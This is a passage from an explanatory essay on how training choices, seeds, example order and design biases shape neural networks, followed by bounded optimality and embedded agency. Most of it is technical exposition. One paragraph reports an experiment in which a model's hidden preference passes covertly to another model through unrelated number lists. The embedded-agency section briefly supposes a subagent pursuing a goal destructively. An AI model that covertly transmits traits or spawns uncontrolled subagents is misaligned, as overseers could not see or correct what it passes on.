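Even with a fixed objective and fixed tasks, training can produce many different systems that score equally well. The earlier problem of finding two numbers that sum to 10 is a small example. Most AI systems learn by gradient descent, which repeatedly changes each number a little in the direction that reduces the error. In this problem it changes both numbers by the same amount, so the gap between them stays the same. If it starts from 0 and 0, it ends at 5 and 5, and if it starts from 4 and 0, it ends at 7 and 3. Both answers have zero error, and which one it reaches depends only on the starting point.

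A neural network has much more of this freedom, because its behaviour depends on thousands or billions of adjustable numbers, called weights. The designer chooses the architecture, which is how the network combines its weights with an input to produce an output. The initial weights and the order of the training examples are usually random. Any of these can affect what the trained network does in cases that its training examples don't settle.

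### Whether AlphaZero started from nothing

In *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge* (2017), DeepMind wrote that AlphaGo Zero, AlphaZero's predecessor, started "tabula rasa", or as a blank slate. Its network began with random weights and learned only from games against itself. But the psychologist Gary Marcus replied in *Innateness, AlphaZero, and Artificial Intelligence* (2018) that DeepMind's programmers had built in a great deal.

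DeepMind gave AlphaGo Zero the rules of Go, the layout of the board, and tree search, a procedure that looks ahead through possible moves and the replies that could follow. Its network was convolutional, which means that it applied the same small pattern detectors all over the board. A detector that covers 3 by 3 points needs nine weights for the whole 19-by-19 board. Connecting each of the 361 points to every point in the next layer would take 130,321 weights, and the network would have to learn the same pattern separately in each corner. AlphaGo Zero also used the eight equivalent rotations and reflections of a Go position. Chess lacks this symmetry, so DeepMind left that feature out of its chess program, and Marcus points out that this decision came from human knowledge of the games.

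Marcus describes cognition as the product of innate algorithms, innate ways of representing the world, innate knowledge, and experience. A true blank slate would have almost none of the first three. He thinks DeepMind's early program for Atari video games was closer to a blank slate than its later programs, since it received only the pixels, the score and the possible joystick moves, and did no tree search. He infers that the later programs owe part of their strength to built-in structure that the Atari program lacked. He also suspects, without offering evidence, that DeepMind tried the Atari program on Go and didn't report that it failed.

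Part of the dispute is about what "human knowledge" means. DeepMind's paper uses the term mainly for human games and advice about strategy. It openly acknowledges that AlphaGo Zero was given the rules, saying the program had no knowledge "beyond basic rules". In the paper's sense, the program did learn Go without human knowledge, though its search method was built in.

Later work partly shows how much of the built-in structure the programs needed. AlphaZero dropped the trick with rotations, even for Go, and still beat a version of AlphaGo Zero. MuZero, which Schrittwieser, Antonoglou and colleagues (2020) introduced in *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model*, searched ahead using a learned model of the game instead of programmed rules. It played the board games about as well as AlphaZero and also did very well at Atari. Marcus had expected that a system for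 both kinds of game would need more built-in machinery than either of the existing ones, so MuZero is evidence against that prediction. But it kept both convolution and tree search, which he considered the most important parts. No designer could remove all the built-in structure, because the no-free-lunch theorems imply that a learner without any bias can't generalise.

Built-in structure also limits what a system can do with its knowledge. Marcus notes that AlphaZero might need retraining from scratch to play on a smaller board or to try to lose, while a human player could do either immediately.

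### A built-in preference for simple functions

Besides biases that engineers chose, such as convolution, neural networks have a more general one that nobody set out to give them. Goldblum and colleagues' results suggested that trained networks rely on a preference for simplicity. In *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor*, Mingard, Rees and colleagues (2025) looked for that preference in untrained networks.

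They used a problem small enough to study closely, in which each function takes a list of seven zeros and ones and returns 0 or 1. There are 128 possible inputs, and therefore 2^128 possible functions, or about 3 × 10³⁸. They gave a ten-layer network random weights 100 million times and recorded which function it computed each time. To estimate a function's complexity, *K*, they measured how much a compression method that exploits repetition could shorten the function's list of 128 outputs.

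Simple functions turned up far more often than complex ones, with a probability that fell roughly as 2^(−*K*), where *K* is the function's complexity in bits. This weighting is much like Solomonoff's prior, with the architecture in place of the universal machine. The number of functions with complexity *K* grows as 2^*K*, which offsets the fall in probability. About a thousand functions have a complexity of 10 bits and about a million have a complexity of 20, but each of the million is a thousand times less likely, so the two groups are equally probable in total. If the probability fell only as 2^(−*K*/2), the 20-bit functions would together be 32 times as probable as the 10-bit ones.

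Mingard and colleagues weakened the network's bias toward simple functions by drawing its initial weights from a distribution eight times as wide. The simplest functions were still about 10²⁵ times as probable as the average function, but complex functions were so numerous that the network usually computed one of them.

They then trained both versions on the correct answers for 64 of the inputs and tested them on the other 64, where a learner with no preference would be right about half the time. When the correct function was simple, the network with the stronger preference made far fewer mistakes than the one with the weaker preference. When it was very complex, both did badly. Across 1,000 training runs on the same examples, the first network most often settled on a function simpler than the correct one, while the second tended to settle on a more complex one. The bias therefore affects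 which mistakes a network makes, much as a visual system that assumes smoothness should make mistakes at sharp edges.

Mingard and colleagues could also predict roughly how often training would produce functions of each complexity. They multiplied the chance that random weights would give such a function by the chance that it would fit the examples. In this small system, training mostly selects from what the untrained network already favoured. They found a similar pattern with photographs and handwritten digits, where a wider spread of initial weights and extra layers led to more mistakes, though they could only measure complexity more roughly there.

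These results help to explain why large networks generalise at all, but they explain less about why one network beats another. Mingard and colleagues think much of the recent progress in models such as GPT-4 comes from further biases introduced by the training method. The designer also sets how widely the initial weights are spread, so even a random starting point is partly designed.

### Giving a network a chosen bias

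If initial weights carry a bias, a researcher could try to choose that bias. McCoy and Griffiths attempted this in *Modeling rapid language learning by distilling Bayesian priors into artificial neural networks* (2023; published in *Nature Communications* in 2025). They wanted to explain how people learn so much about a language from so few examples.

McCoy and Griffiths started from a program by Yang and Piantadosi that learns formal languages, which are sets of strings defined by a rule. The rule "one or more copies of AB", for instance, gives AB, ABAB, ABABAB and so on. The program has an explicit prior that favours languages with short descriptions, and it can learn many of them from ten or fewer examples. McCoy and Griffiths drew thousands of languages from a similar prior. For each one, they copied a neural network, trained the copy on some strings from that language and tested it on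 others. They then adjusted the original network's weights so that the next copy would learn better. After 25,000 rounds of this process, called meta-learning, they had a set of initial weights that suited languages of this sort.

They tested the specially prepared network on 56 languages that they had kept out of its preparation. It needed about as many examples as Yang and Piantadosi's program to reach a given score, while an ordinary network of the same design needed about ten times as many. It was also faster than the program, taking at most two and a half minutes per language, while the program took between one minute and seven days.

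In *Comment on "Modeling rapid language learning by distilling Bayesian priors"*, Well, Tarshish and colleagues (2026) object that this procedure gives the network a good starting point rather than a prior. A prior affects the weight of every hypothesis throughout learning. McCoy and Griffiths's network is trained only to reduce its errors on the training strings, so it stays near its starting point only because training stops early, after 6 to 15 passes through the examples. When Well and colleagues extended the training to 55 passes, errors on the training strings kept falling while errors on new strings rose, most clearly in languages where few of the test strings had appeared in training.

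One could answer that stopping training early itself favours solutions near the starting weights. Well and colleagues reply that the mathematical result behind this idea covers linear regression under special assumptions. Even if it applied more widely, nobody has shown that being near the starting weights is the same as having a short description.

Their criticism of the scoring is easier to check. The original test compared the 25 strings to which the network gave the highest probabilities with the 25 that were actually most probable. One of the languages consists of some number of As followed by the same number of Bs, and each extra pair makes a string a third less likely. The 25 shortest strings account for more than 99.99% of the total probability, so a learner could get a perfect score without learning to count any further. After 1,000 examples, the network got a perfect score, but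 it could predict where a string should end only for strings of up to 38 pairs. With 100,000 examples, the limit was 45. Yang and Piantadosi's program had found the rule, which works for any length.

This failure is good evidence that the network had acquired something different from the program's preference for short rules, though it may not be serious for a model of human learning, since people also lose count of long sequences. Goodale, Mascarenhas and Lakretz (2025), in *Meta-Learning Neural Mechanisms rather than Bayesian Priors*, suggest what the network might have acquired. They found that meta-learning gives a network useful mechanisms, such as counters, that it can reuse in new languages. Preparing a network on one language could help as much as using 5,000, if that language encouraged the right mechanism. A slightly inaccurate counter would also fit Well and colleagues' results,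 because it would work on short strings but its errors would build up on long ones.

### Equal scores and different systems

*Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller and colleagues, 2020) calls the general problem underspecification. A training procedure is underspecified if it can return many systems that do equally well when tested in the usual way, on new examples from the same source as the training data, but behave differently in other settings.

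One of their illustrations is a model of an epidemic. At first, cases grow at the infection rate minus the recovery rate. Suppose each infected person infects 0.5 others a day and recovers after five days on average. Cases then grow at a rate of 0.5 − 0.2 = 0.3. If each person infects only 0.4 others a day but takes ten days to recover, the rate is 0.4 − 0.1, also 0.3, so the two epidemics can't be told apart from the early figures. But in the standard model, about 23% of the population is infected at the peak of the first epidemic, and about 40% at the peak of the second. A program that fits the early figures may return either pair of rates, depending on where it starts its search.

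D'Amour and colleagues found the same thing in neural networks. They trained 50 image classifiers that differed only in the random seed, a number that determines all the computer's random choices. The classifiers were almost equally accurate on ordinary photographs, but their accuracy varied much more on pixelated ones.

In *BERTs of a Feather Do Not Generalize Together*, McCoy, Min and Linzen (2020) trained 100 copies of BERT, a language model that Google released in 2018, to judge whether one sentence implies another. All the copies started with the same pretrained weights. They differed only in the initial weights of a small final layer and in the order of the training examples. On the standard test, every copy scored between 83.6% and 84.8%. On pairs such as "The doctor visited the lawyer" and "The lawyer visited the doctor", where the first sentence doesn't imply the second, their scores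 ranged from 0% to 66%.

In the training data, sentences that share most of their words usually imply each other. A copy of the model that relies only on the words will therefore make similar predictions on the standard test to one that also uses who did what to whom. The training problem lacks the unique solution that Hadamard required of a well-posed problem, so the objective and the training examples cannot determine how a particular copy will behave.

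BERT is small and old by current standards, and its 100 copies shared most of their training. *PolyPythias* (2025) describes a broader experiment, in which researchers trained each language model from scratch. They added 45 runs to an existing collection, which gave them ten seeds at each of five sizes, from 14 million to 410 million weights. The models' performance, internal workings and course of training were largely stable across seeds, with some exceptions. This is reassuring about a model's general ability, but it doesn't contradict the BERT result, because the BERT copies were also stable except on a test for which their training gave little guidance.

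Other work suggests that chance can decide whether a model acquires a particular skill at all. Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025), in *Distributional Scaling Laws for Emergent Capabilities*, trained small models with many different random seeds on tasks such as handling longer sequences than they had seen in training. The results tended to fall into two groups, models that had mastered the task and models that had not. The proportion of successes changed gradually with model size. Somebody who trained only one model of each size could still see a sudden jump in ability, and the size at which it appeared could depend on the seeds.

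Initial weights can also affect how a model responds to later training. *Subliminal Learning* (Cloud, Le and colleagues, 2025) describes an experiment in which a language model told to love owls wrote out lists of numbers. When the researchers trained a second model on these numbers, it too began to name owls as its favourite animal, although the lists never mentioned them. This generally worked only if both models came from the same starting model.

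Language models differ in many ways, so the researchers also tested a small network that recognises handwritten digits, in which they could vary the initial weights alone. They trained a second network on images of random noise to copy only the first network's extra outputs, which had nothing to do with digits. If the second network started with the same initial weights as the first, it could then recognise more than half of real digits. It learned nothing useful from different initial weights, because the weight changes produced by copying helped only when the two networks shared a starting point.

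### The order of lessons

The order of training examples can affect what a network learns, even when the examples and the initial weights are the same. Suppose a small network computes *y* = *w*₁*x*₁ + *w*₂*x*₂, with both weights starting at 0, and trains on one lesson until it makes no error before starting the next. Lesson A is that the input (1, 0) should give 1, and lesson B is that (1, 1) should give 0.

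| Training | Final weights | Answer to A (should be 1) | Answer to B (should be 0) | Answer to a new input, (0, 1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, then B | 0.5 and −0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | −0.5 |
| B, then A | 1 and 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| A and B together | 1 and −1 | 1 | 0 | −1 |

In the first two rows, the later lesson has damaged the earlier one, even though the weights 1 and −1 satisfy both. Researchers call this catastrophic forgetting when it is severe. McCloskey and Cohen described it in 1989, after they trained a network to add one to small numbers and then to add two, and found that it could no longer add one.

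One remedy, rehearsal, is to keep training on old examples. If the tiny network alternates between A and B, its weights approach 1 and −1, and the remaining error halves with each round. Another remedy, elastic weight consolidation, adds a penalty for changing weights that mattered in earlier tasks. Lesson A depends only on *w*₁, so while learning B the network minimises (*w*₁ + *w*₂)² + λ(*w*₁ − 1)². For any positive λ, the minimum is at 1 and −1, so the network learns B without forgetting A. In large networks, tasks that share weights interfere with each other in more complicated ways, and these methods usually reduce forgetting without removing it.

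In *Optimisation Is Not What You Need*, Ibias (2025) claims to prove that no such remedy can succeed. According to his theorem, any optimisation method that stores what it learns in weights will suffer catastrophic forgetting when trained on a different problem. He concludes that such methods cannot lead to artificial general intelligence. If the theorem were true, it would be a serious objection to the claim that optimisation can produce intelligence.

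The tiny network is a counterexample. Training it on lesson A changes the weights from 0 and 0 to 1 and 0. It is then trained on a new lesson, C, in which (0, 1) should give 1. The error on C is (*w*₂ − 1)², which doesn't depend on *w*₁, so training changes only *w*₂ and ends with weights of 1 and 1. The network has now solved a different problem, with different examples and different weights, but its answer to A is still exactly 1.

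The proof goes wrong when Ibias assumes that two sets of weights that solve different problems must give different outputs for *every* input, when they need to differ for only one. In the example, the weights (1, 0) and (1, 1) disagree about (0, 1) but agree about (1, 0). Ibias also states an intermediate theorem that two networks give the same outputs on both sets of examples only if their weights are the same. He then applies it to networks that agree on the first set but, by his own assumption, disagree on the second, which the theorem wouldn't cover even if it were true. His argument that overfitting is unavoidable depends on the same theorem.

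Ibias's definition of catastrophic forgetting is also much too broad, since it counts any change in the answers to earlier examples. A network that went from 98% to 99% sure of a correct answer would count as having forgotten it. He also accepts that further training on the *same* problem does no harm. A company can therefore avoid forgetting by mixing examples of translation, programming and conversation and training one network on all of them as a single problem, as developers of language models do.

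Ibias supports his argument with an experiment on an algorithm called Unsupervised Cognition, which builds explicit representations of its inputs instead of adjusting weights. It reached 95.32% accuracy on a set of breast-cancer records. He then trained it on diabetes records, where it reached 69.70%, and it still scored 95.32% when he retested it on the cancer records. The algorithm seems to have forgotten nothing, which is not very surprising because it stores a literal representation of each input. Ibias notes that a learner that adds each new case to a table doesn't forget the old ones. He doesn't report results for a neural network on the same two tasks. The experiment suggests that keeping tasks separate prevents interference, but modular neural networks can also keep tasks separate.

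### Whether different systems converge

Design, seeds and order would matter less if capable systems ended up alike anyway. In *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, Huh, Cheung and colleagues (2024) argue that they increasingly do, and propose that networks' representations converge on a shared model of the world as the networks become more capable. A representation is the list of numbers a network produces from an input, and the network treats inputs with similar lists as similar.

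To compare two networks, Huh and colleagues take a set of about 1,000 images and find the ten that each network represents most similarly to a given image. The score is the average proportion of images that appear in both lists. Among 78 vision models, those that performed well on a range of tasks resembled one another more than those that performed badly did. The researchers also compared vision models with language models, giving the vision models pictures and the language models the captions. The better a language model was at predicting text, the more its lists matched those of the vision models.

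The highest of these scores between language and vision was about 0.16, where 1 would mean identical neighbours. Two unrelated networks would score about 0.01, so the agreement is not just chance, but more than four-fifths of the neighbours were different. Huh and colleagues leave open whether the gap is mostly noise or a lasting difference. They suggest several causes of convergence, including the preference for simplicity that Mingard and colleagues measured. They also acknowledge a less interesting cause, that AI researchers tend to copy one another's designs.

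In *Harnessing the Universal Geometry of Embeddings*, Jha, Zhang and colleagues (2025) provide some of the best support since then. They trained a program to translate one text model's representations into another's without showing it how both models represented the same text. Its translations were often very close to the second model's own representations, which would hardly be possible unless the two sets had a similar overall shape. But all of these models had learned from text, so the result provides little evidence about the gap between language and vision.

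In *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026) found that several common measures of similarity rise as networks get larger, even when the representations are unrelated. After they corrected for this, most of the apparent convergence in overall structure disappeared. The representations still matched on which inputs are close neighbours, but not on how far apart those inputs are.

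Networks can also produce identical outputs in very different ways. *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning* (Kumar, Clune and colleagues, 2025) compares pairs of small networks that draw the same picture. Visitors to a website bred one network in each pair by repeatedly choosing the pictures they liked, and gradient descent trained the other to copy the result. In the bred network for a picture of a skull, changing a single weight could open and close the mouth, whereas changing a weight in the trained copy usually distorted the picture in ways that made no sense. Each network draws only one picture, so large models may not have the same flaw, but the comparison shows that matching outputs are weak evidence of matching mechanisms. Matching neighbours call for the same caution, because two networks could represent the same sentences as similar and still differ in whether they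 use information about who visited whom.

### Which differences shrink with scale

McCoy and Griffiths's second experiment separates the effects of scale more clearly than comparisons of whole models do. They trained ordinary and specially prepared networks on up to 8.5 million words that English-speaking parents said to their children. They measured perplexity, which is roughly the number of equally likely words a model is choosing between when it predicts the next one, so lower is better.

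| Share of the text | Network size | Ordinary network | Prepared network | Improvement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/32 | small | 57.4 | 51.2 | 11% |
| 1/2 | large | 23.4 | 22.7 | 3% |
| all | large | 19.75 | 19.67 | 0.4% |

When the networks were trained on all the text, their initial weights made almost no difference on ordinary sentences. (The pattern was less regular across all sizes. Large networks trained on very little text also gained almost nothing from weights prepared on formal languages, perhaps because they needed more English to adapt them.) But the fully trained networks still differed on sentences such as "The book on the chair in the room by the kitchen is blue". As McCoy and Griffiths added more phrases like "on the chair", the prepared network usually remained better at telling a correct sentence from an incorrect one. Parents rarely use such sentences with small children,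 so even the full text did not fully determine how the networks handled them.

This fits the results on seeds. More data reduces the influence of the starting point on cases that the data cover, which is why the scores of different runs can agree to within about a percentage point. More data may not reduce that influence on other cases, and a larger network alone won't help there, because it can fit the same examples in even more ways. BERT could still learn either strategy from a hundred times as many sentences in which shared words nearly always signal the same meaning, but a few hundred well-chosen counterexamples might rule one out.

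Evidence is mixed on whether larger networks forget less of their earlier training. *Effect of Scale on Catastrophic Forgetting in Neural Networks* (Ramasesh, Lewkowycz and Dyer, 2022) found that image classifiers with extensive earlier training forgot less as both the network and the earlier training grew. Networks trained from scratch didn't get the same benefit. *An Empirical Study of Catastrophic Forgetting in Large Language Models During Continual Fine-tuning* (Luo, Yang and colleagues, 2023) found that larger language models forgot more, among models with 1 billion to 7 billion weights. The paper suggests that the larger models may have forgotten more because they had more to lose.

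There is little public evidence on whether the random seed changes how the largest current models behave, since training one ten times to compare the results would be extremely expensive. Most users therefore see the result of only one training run, and a model's score on a standard test can't show which of its behaviours another seed would have changed.

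## The solver: limited computation and its place in the world

However a system acquires its abilities, it has to use them in limited time. A chess player with five minutes left must choose both a move and how long to think about it. Thinking longer may lead to a better move, but it uses up time, and so does deciding whether to think longer. Making that decision properly would require deciding how much time to spend on it, which is another decision of the same kind. The player has to stop this regress at some point or lose on time.

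### Choosing a program instead of an action

*Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents* (Russell and Subramanian, 1995) compares several standards of rationality by whether a real machine could meet them. A perfectly rational agent takes the action with the highest expected utility at every instant. No real agent can do this outside trivial environments, because finding the action takes time. An agent with calculative rationality eventually finds the action that was best when it started thinking, but a chess program of this kind might take 10⁵⁰ times too long. Metalevel rationality, which the statistician I. J. Good discussed in 1971, requires the best combination of thinking and acting, given that thinking takes time. Finding that combination also takes thought, and is often harder than solving the original problem.

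Their alternative is to look for the best program that a given machine can run. Let *M* be the machine and *E* a set of environments, each with a probability. *V*(*l*, *M*, *E*) is the expected utility of what *M* actually does in those environments when it runs program *l*, delays included. The best program is

*l*ₒₚₜ = arg max *V*(*l*, *M*, *E*),

where *l* ranges over the programs that *M* can run. An agent that runs such a program is bounded-optimal. It doesn't need to justify how long it thinks in each case, because its program already determines that. The designer still has to find the program, so the regress has moved rather than vanished. But the designer can do that work once, before the clock starts, and the agent benefits in every later decision.

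Suppose a delivery company's computer can plan routes with a quick rule or a full search. The rule earns 6 and loses 1 for computing time, for a net score of 5. The search earns 10 and loses 6, for a net score of 4, so the rule is better. On a machine twice as fast, the time penalties halve and the search is better, with 7 against 5.5. Russell and Subramanian prove that when time carries a fixed penalty and a program is a sequence of such procedures, the best program is the single procedure with the highest reward minus time penalty. The problem of planning routes well therefore has no definite answer until someone specifies the machine.

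Thinking about how to think can still be worthwhile, but only if it gains more than it costs. Suppose that, before computing costs, the quick rule earns 10 on easy routes and 2 on hard ones, which are equally common, while the search earns 10 on both. On the original machine, a program that could tell them apart at a cost of 0.5 would use the rule for easy routes and the search for hard ones. It would earn 6 on average after costs, compared with 5 for the rule alone. If telling them apart cost 2, the average would fall to 4.5, and the company would do better to use the rule on every route.

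This problem is fairly well-behaved by Hadamard's conditions. A computer with 8 megabytes of memory can hold only finitely many programs, so at least one of them must have the best expected results in tournament chess. The best score in route planning changes smoothly as the machine's speed passes 1.25, even though the best planner changes abruptly there.

The best program need not be unique, as a simplified version of one of Russell and Subramanian's examples shows. An agent must act when a bell rings, which is equally likely to happen at any moment in the next 10 seconds. One rule takes 5 seconds and gives an answer worth 0.5. Running it alone scores 0.25 on average, because it finishes in time half the time. Another rule takes 2 seconds and gives an answer worth 0.2. Running it before the slower rule also scores 0.25 on average, because there is a 50% chance that the bell rings when only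 the worse answer is ready and a 30% chance that it rings after the better one is ready.

In other cases a sequence is clearly better. Russell and Subramanian simulated a mail sorter that has to read each address before the next letter arrives. It had 40 neural networks to choose from, and the slower ones were more accurate. At about six letters a minute, the best sequence of networks scored about 7% higher than the best single network on the same hardware. The advantage grew as arrival times became less predictable, because the sorter had usually finished a quick reading by the time it needed an answer.

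A more relaxed standard, asymptotic bounded optimality, accepts a program if it would match every rival on a machine some fixed number of times faster. This helps a designer who doesn't know the deadline. The program can run a procedure suited to a deadline of 1 second, then others suited to 2, 4 and 8 seconds, and so on. If the real deadline turns out to be 5 seconds, the program needs to finish the 8-second procedure, which it does after at most 15 seconds on the original machine. On a machine four times as fast, it finishes in under 4. The designer must still know the environments and what counts as success in them. Russell and Subramanian speculate that good designs will stay the same over a fairly wide range of machine speeds, as long as the machine is neither tiny nor powerful enough to compute the ideal action directly. (Psychologists have used a similar idea to explain the mental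 shortcuts that people take.)

### Whether finding the program is feasible

Knowing that a best program exists doesn't help a designer who can't find it. In *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science*, van Rooij, Guest and colleagues (2024) claim to prove that learning even a slightly human-like program from data is intractable. A problem is tractable if some method can solve it in a time that grows no faster than a fixed power of the problem's size. For a problem of size 100, a method that takes *n*² steps needs 10,000, while one that takes 2ⁿ steps needs about 10³⁰.

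Van Rooij and colleagues imagine an engineer, Dr Ingenia, who can collect as many examples as she likes of situations and what people do in them. The examples contain no errors, and she may use any learning method, including ones nobody has invented yet. She has to find a program, no longer than some limit *K*, that behaves like a person slightly more often than chance. If 2 of 8 possible responses to a situation are human, a program that responds at random is right 25% of the time. Hers must beat that by a margin that doesn't shrink too fast as situations become more complex. She may even fail on most attempts. They call this problem AI-by-Learning.

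The proof relies on another problem, Perfect-vs-Chance. The task is to take a source of paired data, *x* and *y*, where *y* is 0 or 1, and decide which of two cases holds, given a promise that one does. Either some short, efficient program predicts *y* from *x* perfectly, or no short program predicts it noticeably better than a coin toss. Shuichi Hirahara proved in 2022 that this is NP-hard, even though the two cases are so different. An efficient solution would therefore also solve a huge class of other problems with no known efficient method, and most computer scientists believe that none exists.

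Suppose Dr Ingenia had an efficient learning method. She could feed it the pairs from Perfect-vs-Chance, treating each *x* as a situation and each *y* as what a person did, and then test the learned program on new pairs. If a perfect predictor existed, her method would eventually return a program that beat chance. If none existed, no program could beat chance except by luck, which a large enough test would rule out. Her method would therefore solve Perfect-vs-Chance efficiently. Since no efficient solution exists, van Rooij and colleagues conclude that she can't have an efficient learning method.

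They conclude from this that any AI system built in the next few decades will be at best a "decoy" that fails to capture human behaviour even approximately, although they accept that human thought may be a form of computation. They conclude the same about single abilities such as language and reasoning. They also argue that building a mind piece by piece wouldn't help, because engineers who could efficiently make and combine the pieces would have an efficient method for building the whole.

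*Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible* (Guerzhoy, 2024) identifies a gap in this argument. Dr Ingenia's task is to learn from examples of human behaviour, but the proof needs her method to work on *any* data that a computer could efficiently generate. A method might learn human behaviour well and fail on the peculiar data that make Perfect-vs-Chance hard. The proof uses no facts about people, so the same reasoning would imply that it is intractable to learn whether a picture's average brightness is above 128 on a scale from 0 to 255, although this is plainly easy to learn.

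Finding the shortest route through a set of cities is a similar problem. It is NP-hard in general, but if all the cities lie on a circle, the shortest route follows the circle. Showing that a particular case is hard therefore requires knowing something about it. Guerzhoy points out that human behaviour is highly structured. Chess players, for example, nearly always make legal moves. A learner with a suitable inductive bias might exploit such structure, as convolutional networks do with photographs.

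One possible defence is that people can carry out any algorithm with pen and paper, including ones such as encryption, whose results are practically impossible to predict from examples. Guerzhoy doubts that people can follow arbitrary algorithms in their heads. If they write down the intermediate steps, a learner that sees those steps has an easier task. If the learner can't see them, the task may be impossible, as it is for messages encrypted with a secret random key. Failing to predict such messages wouldn't normally count against someone's intelligence.

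Guerzhoy's objection defeats the proof as an argument about human-like AI. Van Rooij and colleagues describe their result as a lower limit on the real difficulty because they gave Dr Ingenia perfect data. But they also required her method to cope with data that no human would produce, which makes her task harder than the real one. The proof still shows a general result about learning, that no efficient method can learn every efficiently computable pattern. Like the no-free-lunch theorems, this means that a learner needs assumptions suited to its task, but it doesn't rule out finding them. Guerzhoy has not shown that human behaviour is learnable, and he agrees that nobody has proved that AGI is inevitable. In 2026, Van Rooij and Guest were still arguing that near-future AI systems will only be decoys. Tests showing that particular systems make errors no human would make would support that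 view of those systems, even without the theorem.

### When the agent is part of the environment

An agent that makes decisions in the real world is part of that world, unlike a designer who compares programs from outside. AIXI's theory leaves this out. AIXI is incomputable, so it is not part of any world it considers, and nothing that happens in those worlds can damage or rewrite it.

In *Embedded Agency*, Demski and Garrabrant (2019) explain the difference with two characters. Alexei is playing a video game. He sees only the screen, acts only through the controller, and can hold every possible version of the game in his mind. For him the game is a function from button presses to results, and he only has to choose the presses with the best result. Emmy lives inside the world she is trying to affect. Her decision is part of that world, and she will make only one, so it is unclear what function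 she could be maximising. The usual arg max requires a result for every action, including the ones she won't take.

This can cause trouble even in a trivial choice between a $5 note and a $10 note. Suppose the agent knows its own program well enough to be certain that it will take the $5. The probability of taking the $10 is then zero, so the expected value conditional on taking the $10 is zero divided by zero.

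An agent that reasons by logical proof can go wrong in a stranger way. Demski and Garrabrant describe one that tries to prove what it would get from each note. It takes the $5 if it can prove that the $5 would bring more, and otherwise takes the $10. Consider the statement "if I take the $5 I get $5, and if I take the $10 I get $0". If the agent could prove this, it would take the $5 and get $5, making the first half true. The second half would also be true, because in standard logic an "if" statement is true whenever its condition is false, and the agent doesn't take the $10. So if the statement is provable, it is true, and the agent can prove this conditional. By a theorem Martin Löb published in 1955, anyone who can prove "if this statement is provable, it is true" can also prove the statement itself. If the agent searches for long enough, it therefore finds the proof and takes the $5.

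Making the agent uncertain about its own choice avoids dividing by zero, but doesn't guarantee sensible expectations. An agent that always turns left might reason that it would turn right only if a cosmic ray had damaged its circuits, and that a damaged agent would come to harm. It would then keep turning left for a bad reason and, like the robot that believes the hall is hell, avoid the experience that could correct its belief.

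Forcing the agent to try each action at random now and then would provide that experience, but the experience may be misleading, because an action taken at random can have different consequences from the same action chosen deliberately. In another of Demski and Garrabrant's examples, someone applies to be a security guard, and the interviewer can predict what applicants will do. An applicant who steals as a matter of policy won't get the job, but a theft that happens at random might go unpredicted and unpunished.

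Predictors can also make the best action differ from the best policy. Alice draws a card that is equally likely to be high or low, and may show it to Bob, who then states the probability *p* that it is high. Alice loses *p*² dollars. If her card is low, showing it costs her nothing, while hiding it costs her 25 cents if Bob then says 50%. But if she always shows low cards, Bob will know that a hidden card is high, and she will lose a dollar whenever she draws one. That policy costs her 50 cents on average, while never showing a card costs 25 cents. Before the draw, Alice should therefore prefer a policy of hiding low cards. Choosing a program instead of an action, as Russell and Subramanian recommend, would give her that policy, but only if she could work out all the relevant situations beforehand.

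Emmy can't do that in general, because she is smaller than her world and can't store an exact model of it. Her prior may therefore give the true world no weight. Bayesian prediction still has a guarantee in this case. If she gives some predictor an initial weight of 1/1,024, her total loss in bits will exceed that predictor's by at most 10, even if neither has the true model. However, Demski and Garrabrant note that the known guarantees about how well AIXI *acts* do require the true environment to be among those it considers. Self-reference adds a further problem. If a road crew reads a map of the road it is about to build and then deliberately builds something else, no published map can be accurate, however large it is.

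An embedded agent can also change itself, or create subagents with goals of their own. An agent whose goal is to save the world might build a subagent to raise money, and the subagent might raise it in a way that destroys the world. An agent could also create such a subagent by accident if it searches a large set of programs for one that works well, since some of the programs may be optimisers themselves.

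People are embedded agents, and they have no trouble taking the $10. Demski and Garrabrant's examples show that the standard theory doesn't explain how people do this, and that giving AIXI a smaller computer wouldn't explain it either.

### Building AIXI into its world

The most direct repair is to have AIXI predict its own actions as well as its percepts. *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (Wyeth and Hutter, 2025) studies such an agent, Joint AIXI, which applies Solomonoff's prior to the whole history of actions and percepts. Joint AIXI therefore treats its actions as evidence about the world it is in, much as someone who notices they are carrying an umbrella might infer that rain is likely.

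They prove that this can interfere with learning even in an extremely simple environment, which just repeats the agent's action, 0 or 1, back to it as a percept. For some sequences of actions, Joint AIXI's predictor never becomes permanently confident of this pattern, and the probability it gives to the whole series of correct percepts falls towards zero. The ordinary AIXI mixture always gives the correct series at least some fixed positive probability, because one of its hypotheses is that the environment repeats the action.

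Part of the trouble comes from missing probability, which Wyeth and Hutter could elsewhere interpret as death or as ignorance. Suppose the predictor gives 60% to the correct percept and 10% to the wrong one, and leaves 30% unassigned. Rescaling these two to total 100% raises the correct percept to about 86%. Wyeth and Hutter prove that a predictor that rescales at every step eventually learns any deterministic computable environment, whatever the actions are. They don't know whether this extends to environments that involve chance, but they think it unlikely.

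The negative theorem assumes that an adversary chooses the actions, and no computer program could generate the harmful sequence. Joint AIXI chooses its own actions and may never produce such a sequence, so it is an open question whether it would behave badly in practice. Wyeth and Hutter prefer an earlier design, reflective AIXI, which uses an idealised device called a reflective oracle. The oracle answers questions about what programs will do, including programs that consult the oracle, and gives random answers where a definite one would lead to a paradox. Reflective AIXI can therefore belong to the class of things it reasons about. A computer can approximate it with guesses that improve over time. But the theory assumes unlimited computation, so it is unclear how it applies to an agent that tries to make itself faster.

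*Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) develops another version of the idea, for worlds with several learning agents. Each agent predicts its own actions together with its percepts, and so forms beliefs about itself as part of the world. This matters most when agents resemble one another. Suppose an agent and its exact copy must each choose whether to cooperate. Each scores 3 if both cooperate and 1 if neither does, while a lone defector scores 5 and the other scores 0. An agent that takes the copy's choice as fixed will defect, because defecting scores higher whatever the copy does. An agent that treats its own choice as evidence about the copy's expects 3 from cooperating and 1 from defecting, so it cooperates.

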